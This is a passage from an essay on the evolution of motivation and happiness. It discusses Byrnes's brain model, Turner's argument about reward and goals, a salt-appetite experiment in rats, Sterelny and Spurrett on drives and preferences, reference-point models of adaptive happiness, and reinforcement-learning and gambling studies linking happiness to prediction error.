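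This avoids much of Turner's problem, because no inherited circuit has to find the concept of a fig. Genes can fix where the predictor's output goes, and learning determines which concepts activate the predictor. The same arrangement lets inherited reactions guide planning. If the forager considers a walk to the grove, her predictors respond to the imagined figs. The steering part then rewards the thought, which makes her more likely to keep it in mind and act on it. If she imagines meeting a leopard on the way, other predictors respond and the plan becomes less attractive.

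Conditioning experiments, in which animals learn to react to a signal before food or pain arrives, give good support to the idea that inborn reactions train predictions. Byrnes's sharp division between a part of the brain that learns and a part that steers is more controversial. Byrnes thinks the cortex has little inborn content, whereas Tooby and Cosmides expect many specialised programs there and elsewhere. Some evidence suggests that even basic perception depends on experience. In the 1960s, researchers tested the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear unequal, in 16 societies. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable effect. Such differences make it risky to assume that a mental process is inborn, but they don't show that motives are as flexible as perception.

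Byrnes's account is easiest to apply where the body provides a clear signal, as it does with sugar. Envy is harder to explain because no receptor detects that a neighbour has more figs. He calls this a symbol grounding problem, because something has to connect an inherited social reaction to the learned concept that should trigger it. Faces, voices, laughter and gaze direction could provide some of the training signals, since simple circuits can detect them. But there is no established explanation of how such cues produce envy of a neighbour's figs.

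### Wanting reward and wanting what it taught

In a second essay from 2022, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that training the forager with reward to seek figs doesn't mean she wants the reward itself. He argues that reward changes an agent by strengthening whatever thoughts and actions led to it. When the forager sees a ripe tree, walks over and eats, reward strengthens the connection between seeing such a tree and approaching it. It doesn't strengthen a desire for the reward signal in her brain, because the thought that this signal was about to rise played no part in what she did.

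The difference would matter if a trader offered the forager a device that produced the same reward signal whenever she pressed a button. If she wanted only the signal, she should take the device and stop looking for figs. But if she has learned through reward to want figs, or to want her children fed, she may refuse because the device would provide neither. She could also refuse because she predicts it would change what she wants. A person who has never taken an addictive drug may avoid it for the same reason, although he believes it would be intensely pleasant.

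People can still want reward itself. They sometimes choose an activity only because they know it feels good. On Byrnes's account, the thought of feeling good can become associated with reward just as the thought of figs can, so it can become a goal. Turner's argument shows that learning from a signal doesn't by itself make the signal the learner's goal. Which goals an agent acquires depends on what it can represent, what it experiences, and which thoughts are active when reward arrives.

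### Rats and a cue for salt

An experiment by Robinson and Berridge (2013) shows that an inherited drive can change the value of something an animal has learned about, without any new experience of reward. They repeatedly inserted a small metal lever into each rat's cage just before giving the rat a solution about as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats found the taste disgusting and learned to turn away from the lever.

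Robinson and Berridge then made the rats severely short of sodium, a state the animals had never been in. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached it, jumped on it and gnawed it. They had not yet tasted the salt again, so they could not have learned that it now tasted good. Every earlier appearance of the lever had been followed by something unpleasant.

A simple theory of reinforcement cannot easily explain this result. If a rat stores only a running estimate of how good or bad the lever has been, the estimate should stay negative until the rat has a better experience with it. The agent in the hungry-thirsty experiment learned this way, so it had to try actions while thirsty before it could learn their value in that state. The rats must also have stored something about what the lever predicted. When their bodies ran short of sodium, an inherited appetite made the predicted outcome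 attractive.

Byrnes's account explains this well. During training, a predictor could learn that the lever meant salt even while salt was unpleasant. Once sodium ran low, the steering part would respond positively to the same prediction, changing the rats' reaction but not their world-model, which was still accurate.

The rats needed only a modest world-model for this, however. A link from the lever to the taste of salt would be enough, together with a circuit that makes the link attractive when sodium is low. The rats did not have to imagine eating or make a plan, and chewing a metal lever gets them no salt. Earlier experiments suggest a somewhat richer model, because rats that had learned about a source of salt when they did not need it later returned to it, or worked for it, when they became short of sodium. Salt appetite is also a special case, since sodium shortage was a recurring danger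 for which selection could prepare an animal. The result doesn't show that every need can immediately change the value of every learned cue.

Researchers have begun to identify the circuits involved. Robinson and Berridge found more activity in several connected regions, including the ventral pallidum, which lies deep in the forebrain. *Context-driven Salt Seeking Test (Rats)* (2018) describes earlier evidence that this region tracks the changing value of cues for salt before and after sodium loss, and that it plays an important role in salt seeking. These findings help locate where in the brain the value changes, but they don't establish how rats represent the salt.

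### Sterelny on drives and preferences

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny uses "drive" and "preference" more narrowly than economists and biologists often do. Spurrett (2015) sets out his distinction in *The Natural History of Desire*. A drive signals that the body has moved away from a healthy state, and it often motivates an animal through a feeling such as thirst. A preference depends on representing a goal in the outside world, which lets an animal reason about how to reach it. A drive is enough to explain why the forager drinks when her throat is dry, but she is acting on a preference if she carries water on a trip because she expects to need it tomorrow.

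Sterelny contrasts drives with beliefs, and thinks that drives work well for most animals. A cockroach runs when hairs on its body detect a gust of air, which is a good rule as long as gusts usually come from predators. But other animals can exploit simple cues. Some predators imitate the flashes of fireflies and eat the males that come looking for a mate. Selection can then favour an animal that combines several kinds of evidence, which is a step towards belief. Reed-warblers, for example, judge whether an egg is a cuckoo's by its size, colour, shape and timing, and by whether they have recently seen a cuckoo nearby.

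Sterelny argues that there is much less need for this inside the body. The parts of an animal share an interest in its reproduction, so its stomach gains nothing by sending false signals of hunger, and selection should make such signals clearer over time. When two drives conflict, an inherited ranking can settle which one controls behaviour. Sterelny thinks that humans, and perhaps a few other species, also benefited from having preferences, which help with new needs, large numbers of possible actions and conflicts between motives. But he doubts that preferences have completely replaced drives, even in humans.

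Spurrett replies that signals inside the body can be unclear even when no one is sending false ones. Saccharin activates receptors for sugar, and the response of salt receptors depends on how much sodium is already in the body. The mix of temperature receptors varies across the face. The nose has about eight cold receptors for every warmth receptor, the cheeks have about four, and the lips have almost no cold receptors. The brain has to combine these signals before it can tell much about whether the animal is too cold.

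He also argues that even a perfectly clear signal of need would often not be enough for an animal to choose a good action. If the forager is thirsty, she can walk to the river or eat figs, which contain water as well as sugar. The river may be closer but have crocodiles, while the figs may require a long walk in the heat. Being a little thirsty many times does less damage than being eaten once. A fixed ranking of thirst above hunger doesn't account for these risks and benefits, so Spurrett thinks selection could favour a more general sensitivity to the returns from different actions.

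Spurrett's last objection is to Sterelny's definition of a preference. Spurrett thinks our ordinary notion of desire centers on strength of motivation, so that an agent who can't do both of two things does the one she wants more. An agent can then have a preference, which attaches a value to an action, without being able to reason about means and ends. This makes preferences far more widespread than Sterelny allows, but part of the disagreement now comes from the definition. Sterelny could accept that many animals assign values to actions and still say that few reason about goals.

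In later work, Spurrett argues that preferences could have evolved before beliefs. *The Descent of Preferences* (2018) argues that selection can favour internal states that represent the expected value of actions. *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* points to computer programs that learn which action is best in each situation without modelling what it will lead to. Programs that use Q-learning, for example, produce estimates that rank actions, so the estimates function as preferences, but they don't describe the world. Spurrett warns against relying too heavily on this example, because researchers often give these programs information that an animal would have to work out for itself. A chess program, for instance, may receive the exact position of every piece.

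The salt experiment does not fit neatly into either of Sterelny's two categories. The rats responded to a bodily need, which looks like a drive, but their response depended on what they had learned about the lever. The experiment also shows a limit of the simple learning programs in Spurrett's argument, which would not assign the lever a higher value until something good followed it. Mammals seem to have some motives that combine an inherited need with learned information about how to meet it, even when they are not planning in Sterelny's sense.

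Humans can also learn new ends. In *From fitness to utility*, Sterelny says he gave up sugar in his tea and coffee for his health and eventually stopped wanting it. People who become vegetarians for moral reasons can struggle to give up meat at first and later find it disgusting. Culture also changes tastes, since children learn what their community considers edible, shameful or worth having.

Learning what to value has a weakness that learning facts doesn't. If the forager wrongly believes that the upper grove is ripe, she will find the trees bare and correct her belief. But if she learns to value something that reduces her fitness, she may get it and never notice a problem. Sterelny argues that small traditional societies partly solved this because children took most of their values from their parents. Families with very harmful values left fewer children to pass them on, and groups with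 harmful customs may have lost out to others. These pressures are weaker in large societies, where children learn from many people outside the family. Sterelny concludes that people there are still fairly good at getting what they want, but that getting it is less likely to help them reproduce. He acknowledges that how much competition between groups contributed is controversial, but the argument about parents doesn't depend on it.

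## Why satisfaction is relative and does not last

A forager who has learned to value figs still has to decide which of two walks will bring home more of them. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2005; final version 2007) argue that satisfaction fades because this helps her compare such options. They treat happiness as a measuring instrument with limited range and precision. It works best when its scale centres on the outcomes she is choosing between, so the scale has to shift when her prospects change.

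### Happiness on a limited scale

In Rayo and Becker's model, the forager chooses an action, such as a route, which yields an output *y*, such as kilograms of figs, that depends partly on luck. She then feels happiness *V*(*y*), which must lie between 0 and 1. Before setting out, she compares the routes by the average happiness each would bring. If two averages differ by no more than a small amount ε, she can't tell them apart, and she picks at random among the routes that seem as good as the best.

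Selection favours the function *V* that leaves the fewest worse routes in that group. Neither limit would cause a problem alone. If she could detect any difference, she could rank all her options correctly even on a bounded scale. If happiness had no bounds, a steep enough function would make every difference large enough to notice.

Suppose a forager's best route yields 10 kilograms on average and another yields 9.8, each with a standard deviation of 1. She cannot notice a difference in expected happiness of ε or less, where ε is 0.01. In a simple design, her happiness rises evenly from 0 for an empty basket to 1 for 20 kilograms. Expected happiness then differs between the routes by 0.2/20, or 0.01, which is just too little for her to notice. The difference is this small because most of the happiness scale covers hauls she almost never brings home.

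She can tell the routes apart more easily if her happiness steps from 0 to 1 at 10 kilograms. The best route then makes her happy 50% of the time and the other about 42%, and the difference of 0.079 is nearly eight times what she needs to tell them apart. If the step is at 7 kilograms instead, both routes almost always make her happy, and the difference falls to about 0.001. She would then confuse the best route with any route whose average is within about 0.7 kilograms of it, compared with 0.03 kilograms for a step at 10.

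The general argument starts from the difference in expected happiness between the best route and a rival:

∫ *V*(*y*) [*f*(*y* | best) − *f*(*y* | rival)] d*y*

Here *f* is the probability density of each haul on a given route. The integral is largest when *V* is 1 for every haul more likely on the best route and 0 for every haul more likely on the rival. Two bell curves of equal width cross once, halfway between their averages, so the best function is a single step from 0 to 1 at that point. If the averages are 10 and 9.8, the step is at 9.9, which does very slightly better than a step at 10. Rayo and Becker take the rival to be the worst route that she still confuses with the best. As ε shrinks, this rival gets closer to the best route, and the step approaches the best route's average haul.

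Economists use similar mathematics to design bonuses. If an employer sees only a worker's output and must keep the bonus between a fixed minimum and maximum, the strongest incentive is to pay the maximum when output passes a target and the minimum otherwise.

A forager with this design who always takes the best route is still happy on only about half her days, and luck determines which ones. Rayo and Becker note that many languages closely link the word for happiness with words for luck or fortune.

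### How the reference point moves

The position of the step is her reference point, the level of success above which an outcome feels good and below which it feels bad. Suppose the best route used to yield 7 kilograms, and after heavy rains it yields 10. If the step stays at 7, she is happy nearly every day, but her feelings no longer help her choose between routes that yield 10 and 9.8. Once the step moves to 10, she can choose well again, and she is happy half the time, as she was before the rains.

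The best reference point depends on how conditions change. In one of Rayo and Becker's examples, today's conditions are the same as yesterday's plus a random change. Yesterday's haul is then the best prediction of today's, so it becomes the reference point. In other cases, only part of a change persists. If a normal haul is 10, yesterday's was 14, and half of any departure from normal carries over to the next day, the reference point is 12. When the prediction depends on many past days, a person gets used to a change more gradually.

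Comparison with neighbours has a similar explanation. Suppose that good and bad days affect the whole band but don't carry over to the next day. If the forager brings home 6 kilograms, she may have chosen badly, or it may have been a bad day for everyone. If her neighbours averaged 5, she probably did well. The neighbours' average is the best reference point because subtracting it removes the luck they all share. This explanation holds even if bringing home more food doesn't attract mates or allies, although Rayo and Becker accept that such advantages would also make people care about relative success.

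When some luck is shared and individual differences persist, the best reference point combines both comparisons:

reference point = her haul yesterday + neighbours' average today − neighbours' average yesterday

She is happy if her haul has grown by more than her neighbours' average, a comparison that statisticians call a difference in differences. For example, suppose her neighbours permanently increase their hauls while hers stays the same:

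| Day | Her haul | Neighbours' average | Her reference point |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 10 | 14 | 10 |

(The reference point on day 1 assumes both hauls were also 10 the day before.) On day 2, she falls far short of her reference point. By day 3, she is level with it again, although the gap between her and her neighbours is as wide as before. Rayo and Becker suggest that this is why people may be bothered less by a neighbour who has always been richer than by one who has just overtaken them.

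In each of these cases, subtracting the reference point from her output leaves only the new luck that she doesn't share with her neighbours. This luck has the same distribution every day, so her expected happiness stays constant however large her output becomes.

### From a step to a curve

Real happiness comes in degrees. In an appendix, Rayo and Becker replace the bounds with a cost of strong feelings. They assume that some neutral level of happiness, *V*₀, is best for the body, and that a departure of size *d* from it costs *d*ⁿ/*n*, where *n* is at least 2. If luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best function above the reference point *ŷ* is

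*V* − *V*₀ = (*y* − *ŷ*)^(1/(*n* − 1))

Below the reference point, the curve has the same shape upside down. When *n* is 2, the function is a straight line. When *n* is 4, it is a cube root, so a surplus of one kilogram raises her happiness by 1, and a surplus of an eighth of a kilogram raises it by 0.5. The curve approaches a step as *n* increases.

These S-shaped curves resemble the one in prospect theory, an account of risky choice by Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky. In both, each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. But prospect theory's curve is steeper for losses than for gains. Rayo and Becker's example doesn't explain this difference because its curves treat gains and losses alike.

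Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, derive a gradual function in another way. Suppose the forager can see whether a season is poor, normal or rich, but her inherited reference point can't respond to this information. The best function is then a staircase with one step for each kind of season. In their worked example, the height of each step is proportional to the square root of that season's frequency, so a season four times as common has a step twice as high. With many kinds of season, the staircase becomes nearly smooth.

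### Utility as a rank

Robson proposed a different model of limited perception in 2001, and Robson and Robalino develop it further in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (2025). The forager sorts possible hauls into a few categories and can't distinguish hauls within a category. Given two options, she takes the one in the higher category, or picks at random if both are in the same one.

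If she has only two categories, the boundary between them should be at the median haul. Both options then fall in the same half of the distribution 50% of the time, and she picks the worse one in half of those cases, so she makes a mistake 25% of the time. With nine boundaries, the best placement is one at every tenth percentile, which reduces her mistakes to 5% of choices. As the number of boundaries grows, the utility of a haul approaches its percentile rank among the hauls she encounters. The same 10-kilogram haul might rank near the top in a poor valley and near the bottom in a rich one.

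In 2009, the economist Nick Netzer asked which arrangement of boundaries would lose the least fitness, since some mistakes lose more than others. *Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) compares his result with Robson's. In Robson's model, the density of boundaries is proportional to *f*, the density of outcomes, but in Netzer's it is proportional to *f*^(2/3). If hauls near 10 kilograms are eight times as common as hauls near 15, Robson's forager has eight times as many boundaries per kilogram around 10, and Netzer's has four times as many. Categories for rare hauls are wide, so confusing two hauls in the same category can lose a lot of fitness. Netzer's model therefore puts more boundaries there than Robson's does, although utility is still steepest where choices are most frequent.

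Rayo and Becker, like Netzer, describe where utility should end up after it adapts. Robson and colleagues add a simple rule for getting there. Whenever a haul falls between two boundaries, they move a small step towards each other, which narrows frequently used categories. If the steps are small enough, the boundaries end up very close to the places that minimise mistakes, even though the rule uses no knowledge of the distribution. If the chance of moving also depends on the square root of the distance between the boundaries, the rule comes close to Netzer's arrangement. Smaller steps make the final result more accurate but slow the adjustment.

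Robson and Robalino simulated the simpler rule with nine boundaries over 100,000 rounds. After 20,000 rounds, they permanently improved the distribution of rewards, raising the average from 1/2 to 5/6 of the maximum. Average utility rose sharply, then fell back to its original level as the boundaries adjusted to the new distribution.

Steady growth has a more lasting effect in this model. If a single boundary moves up one step after a haul above it and down one step after a haul below it, the forager is satisfied half the time under constant conditions. If her hauls improve by a tenth of a step each day, the boundary must rise on 55% of days and fall on 45% to keep up. The share of days on which she is satisfied therefore remains at 55% for as long as the growth continues. In Rayo and Becker's model, predictable growth would already be part of the reference point, so it would bring no extra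 happiness.

Robson and Robalino think that a taste for growth helps explain why wages often rise with years in a job. They cite a study of airline pilots and intercity bus drivers by the economists Robert Frank and Robert Hutchens. Most of the pilots had trained in the military, and bus driving leaves little room for improvement. Pay rose with experience in both jobs, even though employers had few training costs to recover. This fits a taste for rising income, but employers might also use rising pay to discourage workers from leaving.

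### Decision utility and experienced utility

If the reference point moves after a choice, the forager may feel differently about an outcome than she expected to when she chose it. Robson and Samuelson study this in a two-period model. Suppose she decides whether to move to a new valley and later decides how to forage there. In a simple version, good choices add an average of 10 to her fitness each season, and luck in the first season has no effect on the second. When she decides whether to move, her utility function has its step at a total of 20. After the first season, the step moves to 10 more than she has already gained.

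If the first season brings 13 and the second brings 9, her total is 22. She would have given this outcome a utility of 1 when she chose to move, but her target is now 23, so it feels like 0. If the seasons bring 7 and 11, her total is 18. She would have given this outcome a utility of 0, but her target has fallen to 17, so it feels like 1.

On average, decision utility is therefore more extreme than experienced utility in both directions, so outcomes that looked very good feel less good than expected, and those that looked very bad feel less bad. Kahneman and the psychologist David Schkade found a similar gap when students in Michigan overestimated how satisfied students in California were with their lives. They concluded that such errors could lead to bad decisions about where to live.

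Robson and Samuelson disagree, at least where fitness is the goal. In their model, decision utility leads the forager to the right valley, and experienced utility helps her forage well there. Choosing a valley by experienced utility instead could only reduce her fitness. They say people have no moral duty to maximise fitness, but they also see little reason to treat experienced utility as the right measure of welfare.

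### What happens if she foresees it

A forager who knows that her satisfaction will fade might bring home less today so that tomorrow's haul looks better. Rayo and Becker show that a small reduction makes her happier overall only if the weights of past hauls in her reference point add up to more than one after she discounts future happiness. If her reference point is simply yesterday's haul, giving up a kilogram today lowers tomorrow's reference point by a kilogram, so she loses if she gives even slightly more weight to happiness today than to happiness tomorrow. Holding back never works if her reference point depends on what she knows she could have achieved, because bringing home less doesn't change that.

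Foresight causes more trouble when a choice has consequences in later periods. In one of Robson and Samuelson's examples, an action of size *x* adds *x* to fitness now but subtracts *x*² later. We can think of it as stripping the fig trees, which gives a bigger harvest this season and a smaller one next season. Total fitness is highest when *x* is 1/2, which adds 1/2 now and subtracts 1/4 later. But suppose the forager chooses by how she will feel next season. She knows that her target will rise by whatever she gains now, so the gain won't make her happier, while the later loss will make her less happy. She therefore leaves the trees alone and gives up a net benefit of 1/4.

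In other cases, foresight removes all of an agent's incentive to choose well in the first period. If every first choice leaves her with the same prospects for further gains, her reference point adjusts so that each choice leads to the same expected happiness. Robson and Samuelson conclude that an agent who doesn't anticipate this adjustment has higher fitness. This fits psychological evidence that people underestimate how much they will adapt.

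Robson and Robalino's explanation of rising wages depends on the opposite assumption, that people correctly anticipate how their utility will adapt to different income streams. People then choose the stream with the highest average utility. They might foresee adaptation in some choices and overlook it in others, but neither model explains when each would happen.

Robson and Samuelson's model predicts that people taught to anticipate their experienced utility would appear more patient. They would give less weight to immediate gains and costs that their feelings will soon adjust to, and more to the later effects of their choices. If such training left these choices unchanged, that would be evidence against the model.

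### Why feelings might have limits

All of these results depend on limits to how strongly people can feel or how finely they can compare options. Rayo and Becker suggest that stronger emotions and more precise comparisons would require more energy. Robson and Samuelson cite experiments in which neurons fired faster as researchers increased electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, but only up to a point. As evidence of limited precision, they cite many studies in which people can't reliably distinguish similar sensations. These findings make both limits plausible, but they don't show that people compare expected happiness with a fixed margin of error.

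Experiments on monkeys provide more direct evidence of a utility signal in the brain. In a 2014 study described by Robson and Robalino, the neuroscientists William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz offered two monkeys choices between gambles and guaranteed amounts of juice. They used the choices to estimate a utility function for each monkey, and both functions were S-shaped. When juice arrived unexpectedly, the firing rates of dopamine-producing neurons closely followed these functions.

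This signal may not be the same as happiness. Neuroscientists disagree about whether dopamine mainly supports learning or desire, and the pleasure of eating seems to depend more on opioid receptors. Robson and Robalino consider the evidence for adaptive utility compelling but the evidence about pleasure less clear. The signal the forager uses to compare routes may therefore adapt quickly while her general contentment changes much less.

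### What would count against the model

Rayo and Becker designed their model to explain why people get used to things and compare themselves with others, so these facts are only weak evidence for it. Both facts also have other possible explanations. The psychologist Shane Frederick and the economist George Loewenstein have argued that getting used to things protects people from extreme emotional states. People may compare themselves with others because it helps them learn or because high status brings direct benefits.

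In the model, the forager adapts fully to changes that usually last and only partly to changes that are usually temporary. If people adapted just as fully to both, this would count against the model. But the test depends on how long each kind of change usually lasted in ancestral conditions, which researchers may not know. The model also combines food, health and the well-being of friends into a single output, so it doesn't explain why people might get used to some of these more than others. Rayo and Becker leave this for future work.

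They make a clearer prediction about neighbours' past success. A neighbour's current income should reduce a person's satisfaction, but the neighbour's past income should increase it, by as much as the person's own past income reduces it. The prediction would fail if neighbours who had been rich for decades caused as much dissatisfaction as those who had just become rich.

Rayo and Becker think existing surveys already suggest that neighbours' past income has a positive effect on happiness. Suppose a one-unit rise in neighbours' current income raises a person's reference point by 0.9, and a one-unit rise in her own past income raises it by 0.5. If nothing else affected her reference point, a lasting one-unit rise in everyone's income would raise it by 1.4, leaving her less happy than before. To avoid this, the rise in neighbours' past income would have to lower her reference point by at least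 0.4. But this argument assumes that a general rise in income doesn't make people less happy, so it isn't an independent test.

Another test is whom the forager compares herself with. If comparison serves to filter out shared luck, she should care most about people who pick in the same grove, because their hauls help her judge her own choices, and much less about someone in a distant valley with different weather. Equally strong envy of both would be hard to explain this way. If her envy instead depended on whether a person competed with her for mates and allies, the direct benefits of status would explain it better.

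## How discontent speeds learning

The forager in Rayo and Becker's model already knows roughly what each route yields, and her shifting feelings help her compare them. Real foragers also have to learn those yields. Disappointment may help them do so, because an animal learns most from outcomes that differ from what it expected.

### Prediction error

A prediction error is the reward an animal receives minus the reward it expected. Suppose the forager finds a tree she knows nothing about, so her estimate of its reward is 0. Its figs give her a reward of 5, so the error is 5. If she moves her estimate halfway towards the reward she receives each time, it rises to 2.5. The same reward on her next visit produces an error of 2.5 and raises the estimate to 3.75. After many visits the estimate is very close to 5, and another reward of 5 barely changes it. If the tree then yields only 3, the error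 is about −2 and her estimate falls to about 4.

Q-learning, the method in the hungry-thirsty experiment, also counts what an action makes possible:

δ = *r* + γ × (estimate for the best next action) − (estimate for the action just taken)

Here δ is the prediction error, *r* is the reward and γ is a discount factor below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If the forager follows a path she values at 2 and sees a tree worth 5 around a bend, then with γ at 0.9 the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, although she hasn't eaten yet. Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, proposes that joy is a positive prediction error and distress is a negative one.

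### Adding expectations and aspirations to reward

In *The pursuit of happiness*, Rachit Dubey, Thomas Griffiths and Peter Dayan (2022) test whether an agent learns faster if its reward depends on expectations and aspirations. Like Singh and colleagues, they score an agent's lifetime by one reward, which they set as the task, and let it learn from another:

*f* = *w*₁*r* + *w*₂(*r* − *Q*) + *w*₃(*r* − ρ)

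The first term is the task reward. The second is the task reward minus *Q*, the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it took, and the third is the task reward minus ρ, an aspiration level. Each weight lies between 0 and 1. If all three weights are 0.5, the estimate is 0.6 and the aspiration is 0.9, the agent receives 0.75 for a task reward of 1 and −0.75 for a task reward of 0.

The agents live on a grid with walls, where food gives a task reward of 1, poison gives −1, and a few traps are hard to leave. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights in 100 versions of each environment, along with a range of aspiration levels. They also tuned how fast each agent learned and how often it acted at random. They compared the best agents for each of the seven possible combinations of one, two or all three terms. The table gives the average task reward over a lifetime for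 four of these combinations.

| Environment | Task reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small grid, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small grid, agent moves to a random place after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Small grid, food changes corner every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
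| Large grid, agent moves to a random place after each meal | very low | very low | 103 | 130 |

An aspiration alone raised the total by 59% in the first environment and doubled it in the second. When the food moved, expectation and aspiration together more than tripled the total.

An aspiration helps because places the agent has already tried soon look worse than new ones. Singh and colleagues suggested the same reason for why small negative rewards help. With an aspiration of 0.95, for example, an empty cell gives the agent a reward of −0.95, while the food gives it 0.05.

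Expectations help an agent adapt when the food moves. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99, comes to value the food cell at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. After the food is gone, this estimate falls very slowly. The agent with an aspiration of 0.95 receives only 0.05 per step, so its estimate settles at 5. With the expectation term as well, the estimate settles at 1.04, because the reward shrinks as the estimate grows. When the food disappears, this agent's reward drops to about −2, and it soon looks elsewhere.

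### Whether the faster learners were less happy

Dubey and colleagues assume that an agent's happiness at any moment equals *f*, the reward it learns from, and they acknowledge that this blurs the difference between liking something and wanting it. By this measure, an agent with an aspiration is unhappy while it searches and becomes happier once it finds food regularly. The agents that collect the most food tend to be moderately unhappy over their lives. Agents with very low aspirations are happy but do badly. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 gets a reward of 0.1 from every empty cell, so it may never find the food.

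This unhappiness follows partly from the definition. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. If happiness were the same as reward, the constant would change the agent's happiness without changing its problem. They define happiness as the prediction error δ instead. An agent that knows its world perfectly then has an average happiness of zero, since good and bad luck cancel out.

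The choice of definition matters because a fixed aspiration is a constant that the agent subtracts from every reward. For an agent that learns from the aspiration term alone, raising every starting estimate by ρ/(1 − γ) instead has the same effect. If the aspiration ρ is 0.9 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, every estimate starts at 90. This lowers each prediction error by (1 − γ) × 90 = 0.9, as the aspiration does. Both agents would make the same choices and have the same prediction errors, but the one with high starting estimates would receive more reward at every step. Dubey and colleagues tested high starting estimates and concluded that comparison cannot be reduced to them. That may be true of aspirations that change over a lifetime, but high starting estimates can have the same effect on learning as a fixed aspiration.

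### When aspirations do harm

In the large grid, an aspiration alone could make the agent avoid food. Dubey and colleagues studied this in a simpler version that always returned the agent to its starting place after it ate. Each return gave the agent another small negative reward, so its estimate of the starting place's value kept falling, and it began to rate reaching the food as bad because eating sent it back there. In one run, the agent learned to take three steps to reach food in the next cell. The expectation term prevented this avoidance, because an agent that expects something bad and receives 0 gets a positive reward from the difference. Lowering the aspiration by 10% halfway through the agent's life also helped.

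An aspiration can also cause dissatisfaction without any benefit. Dubey and colleagues gave agents 5,000 choices among ten options with random rewards, the best of which averaged 1. When the other options averaged between −1 and 0.9, an agent with a fixed aspiration earned a total of 4,649, while an agent with only the task reward earned 4,384. When the others averaged between 0.87 and 0.97, the agent with the aspiration earned 4,786 and the other earned 4,792. But the aspiration was 3.5, so the agent's reward typically fell short of it by about 2.5. A forager with ten nearly identical groves would likewise gain little from being dissatisfied with them all.

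In another test, the average payoffs drifted throughout the agent's life. A fixed aspiration did worse than no aspiration. The best strategy started the aspiration at 1.5 and raised it by 0.005 at every step. The agent using this strategy earned the most task reward, but its happiness, as Dubey and colleagues define it, kept falling. In Rayo and Becker's model, by contrast, the reference point moves with the forager's prospects, so her average happiness stays constant.

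### Happiness in a gambling game

People can report how happy they are, so the link between happiness and prediction error can be tested more directly. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, studied it in people gambling for small sums. In the main experiment, 26 people in a brain scanner each made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three choices, they rated their current happiness. Their money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, but their average happiness was 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

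Rutledge and colleagues fitted this equation to each person's ratings:

Happiness(*t*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁ Σ γ^(*t*−*j*) CR*ⱼ* + *w*₂ Σ γ^(*t*−*j*) EV*ⱼ* + *w*₃ Σ γ^(*t*−*j*) RPE*ⱼ*

Each sum covers every choice *j* up to the present one, *t*. CR is a guaranteed amount that the person took, EV is the average payoff of a gamble she took, and RPE is the actual payoff minus that average. CR is zero when she gambles, and EV and RPE are zero when she doesn't. The forgetting factor, γ, averaged 0.61, so a win five choices ago had only 8% of the effect of a win just now.

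All three weights were positive on average, and the weight on prediction error was larger than the weight on expected value. The equation explained an average of 47% of the variation in a person's ratings, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Since RPE is the payoff minus EV, the combined effect of a gamble is

*w*₂EV + *w*₃(payoff − EV) = *w*₃ × payoff − (*w*₃ − *w*₂)EV

A high expectation therefore makes people happier while they wait for the result, but lowers their happiness overall once they know it. Winning nothing disappoints people who could have won £2 and relieves people who could have lost £2.

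Two more laboratory experiments, with 22 and 21 people, produced the same pattern, as did a phone game with 18,420 players. In one of the laboratory experiments, people could always see their total earnings, so their ratings were not simply guesses about how much they had won. Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, independently repeated the study with 50 people, using a preregistered main analysis, and mostly confirmed the results. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, a study of depression and anxiety, added a gradual drift in mood to the equation. The expanded equation explained 47% to 69% of the variation in four data sets, and prediction error again had more weight than expected value.

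These results show that recent events matter more than total winnings, but the evidence that expectations matter is weaker. Daswani and Leike reanalysed the phone data and found that recent winnings alone predicted happiness almost as well as the full equation, with a median *r*² of 0.46 against 0.47. They call their analysis inconclusive because the average reward in the game was close to zero, which made prediction errors hard to distinguish from rewards. The experiment with 21 people provides better evidence. Rutledge and colleagues hid the results of about half the gambles, which let them separate the effect of an expectation before the result from its effect afterwards. When people learned the result, a higher payoff made them happier and a higher expectation made them less happy.

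In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. People's happiness followed their errors in predicting whether they would win more closely than their errors in predicting how much they would win. When probabilities were stable, errors about whether they would win explained 50% of the variation in happiness, while errors about the amount explained 38%. This suggests that happiness tracks what is useful for learning which option to choose. However, a model based only on wins and losses did about as well as the best model in their comparison, explaining 57% of the variation against 58% when probabilities were stable, and 63% against 62% when they changed.

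Even a perfect fit would not show that people learn because they feel disappointed. In the original gambling game, people already knew the odds, so they could learn nothing from prediction errors about how to choose. The feeling might help cause learning, or it might be a by-product of the same signal.

### Choosing goals by expected surprise

So far, errors have changed what an agent thinks of its options. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that an agent could also use them to choose its goals. Once it has a goal, it receives a reward of 1 for being in the goal state and 0 elsewhere. If it chose goals by how much reward it expected, it would keep choosing the nearest easy one. Gershman's agent instead chooses the goal with the highest expected prediction error:

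*U* = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

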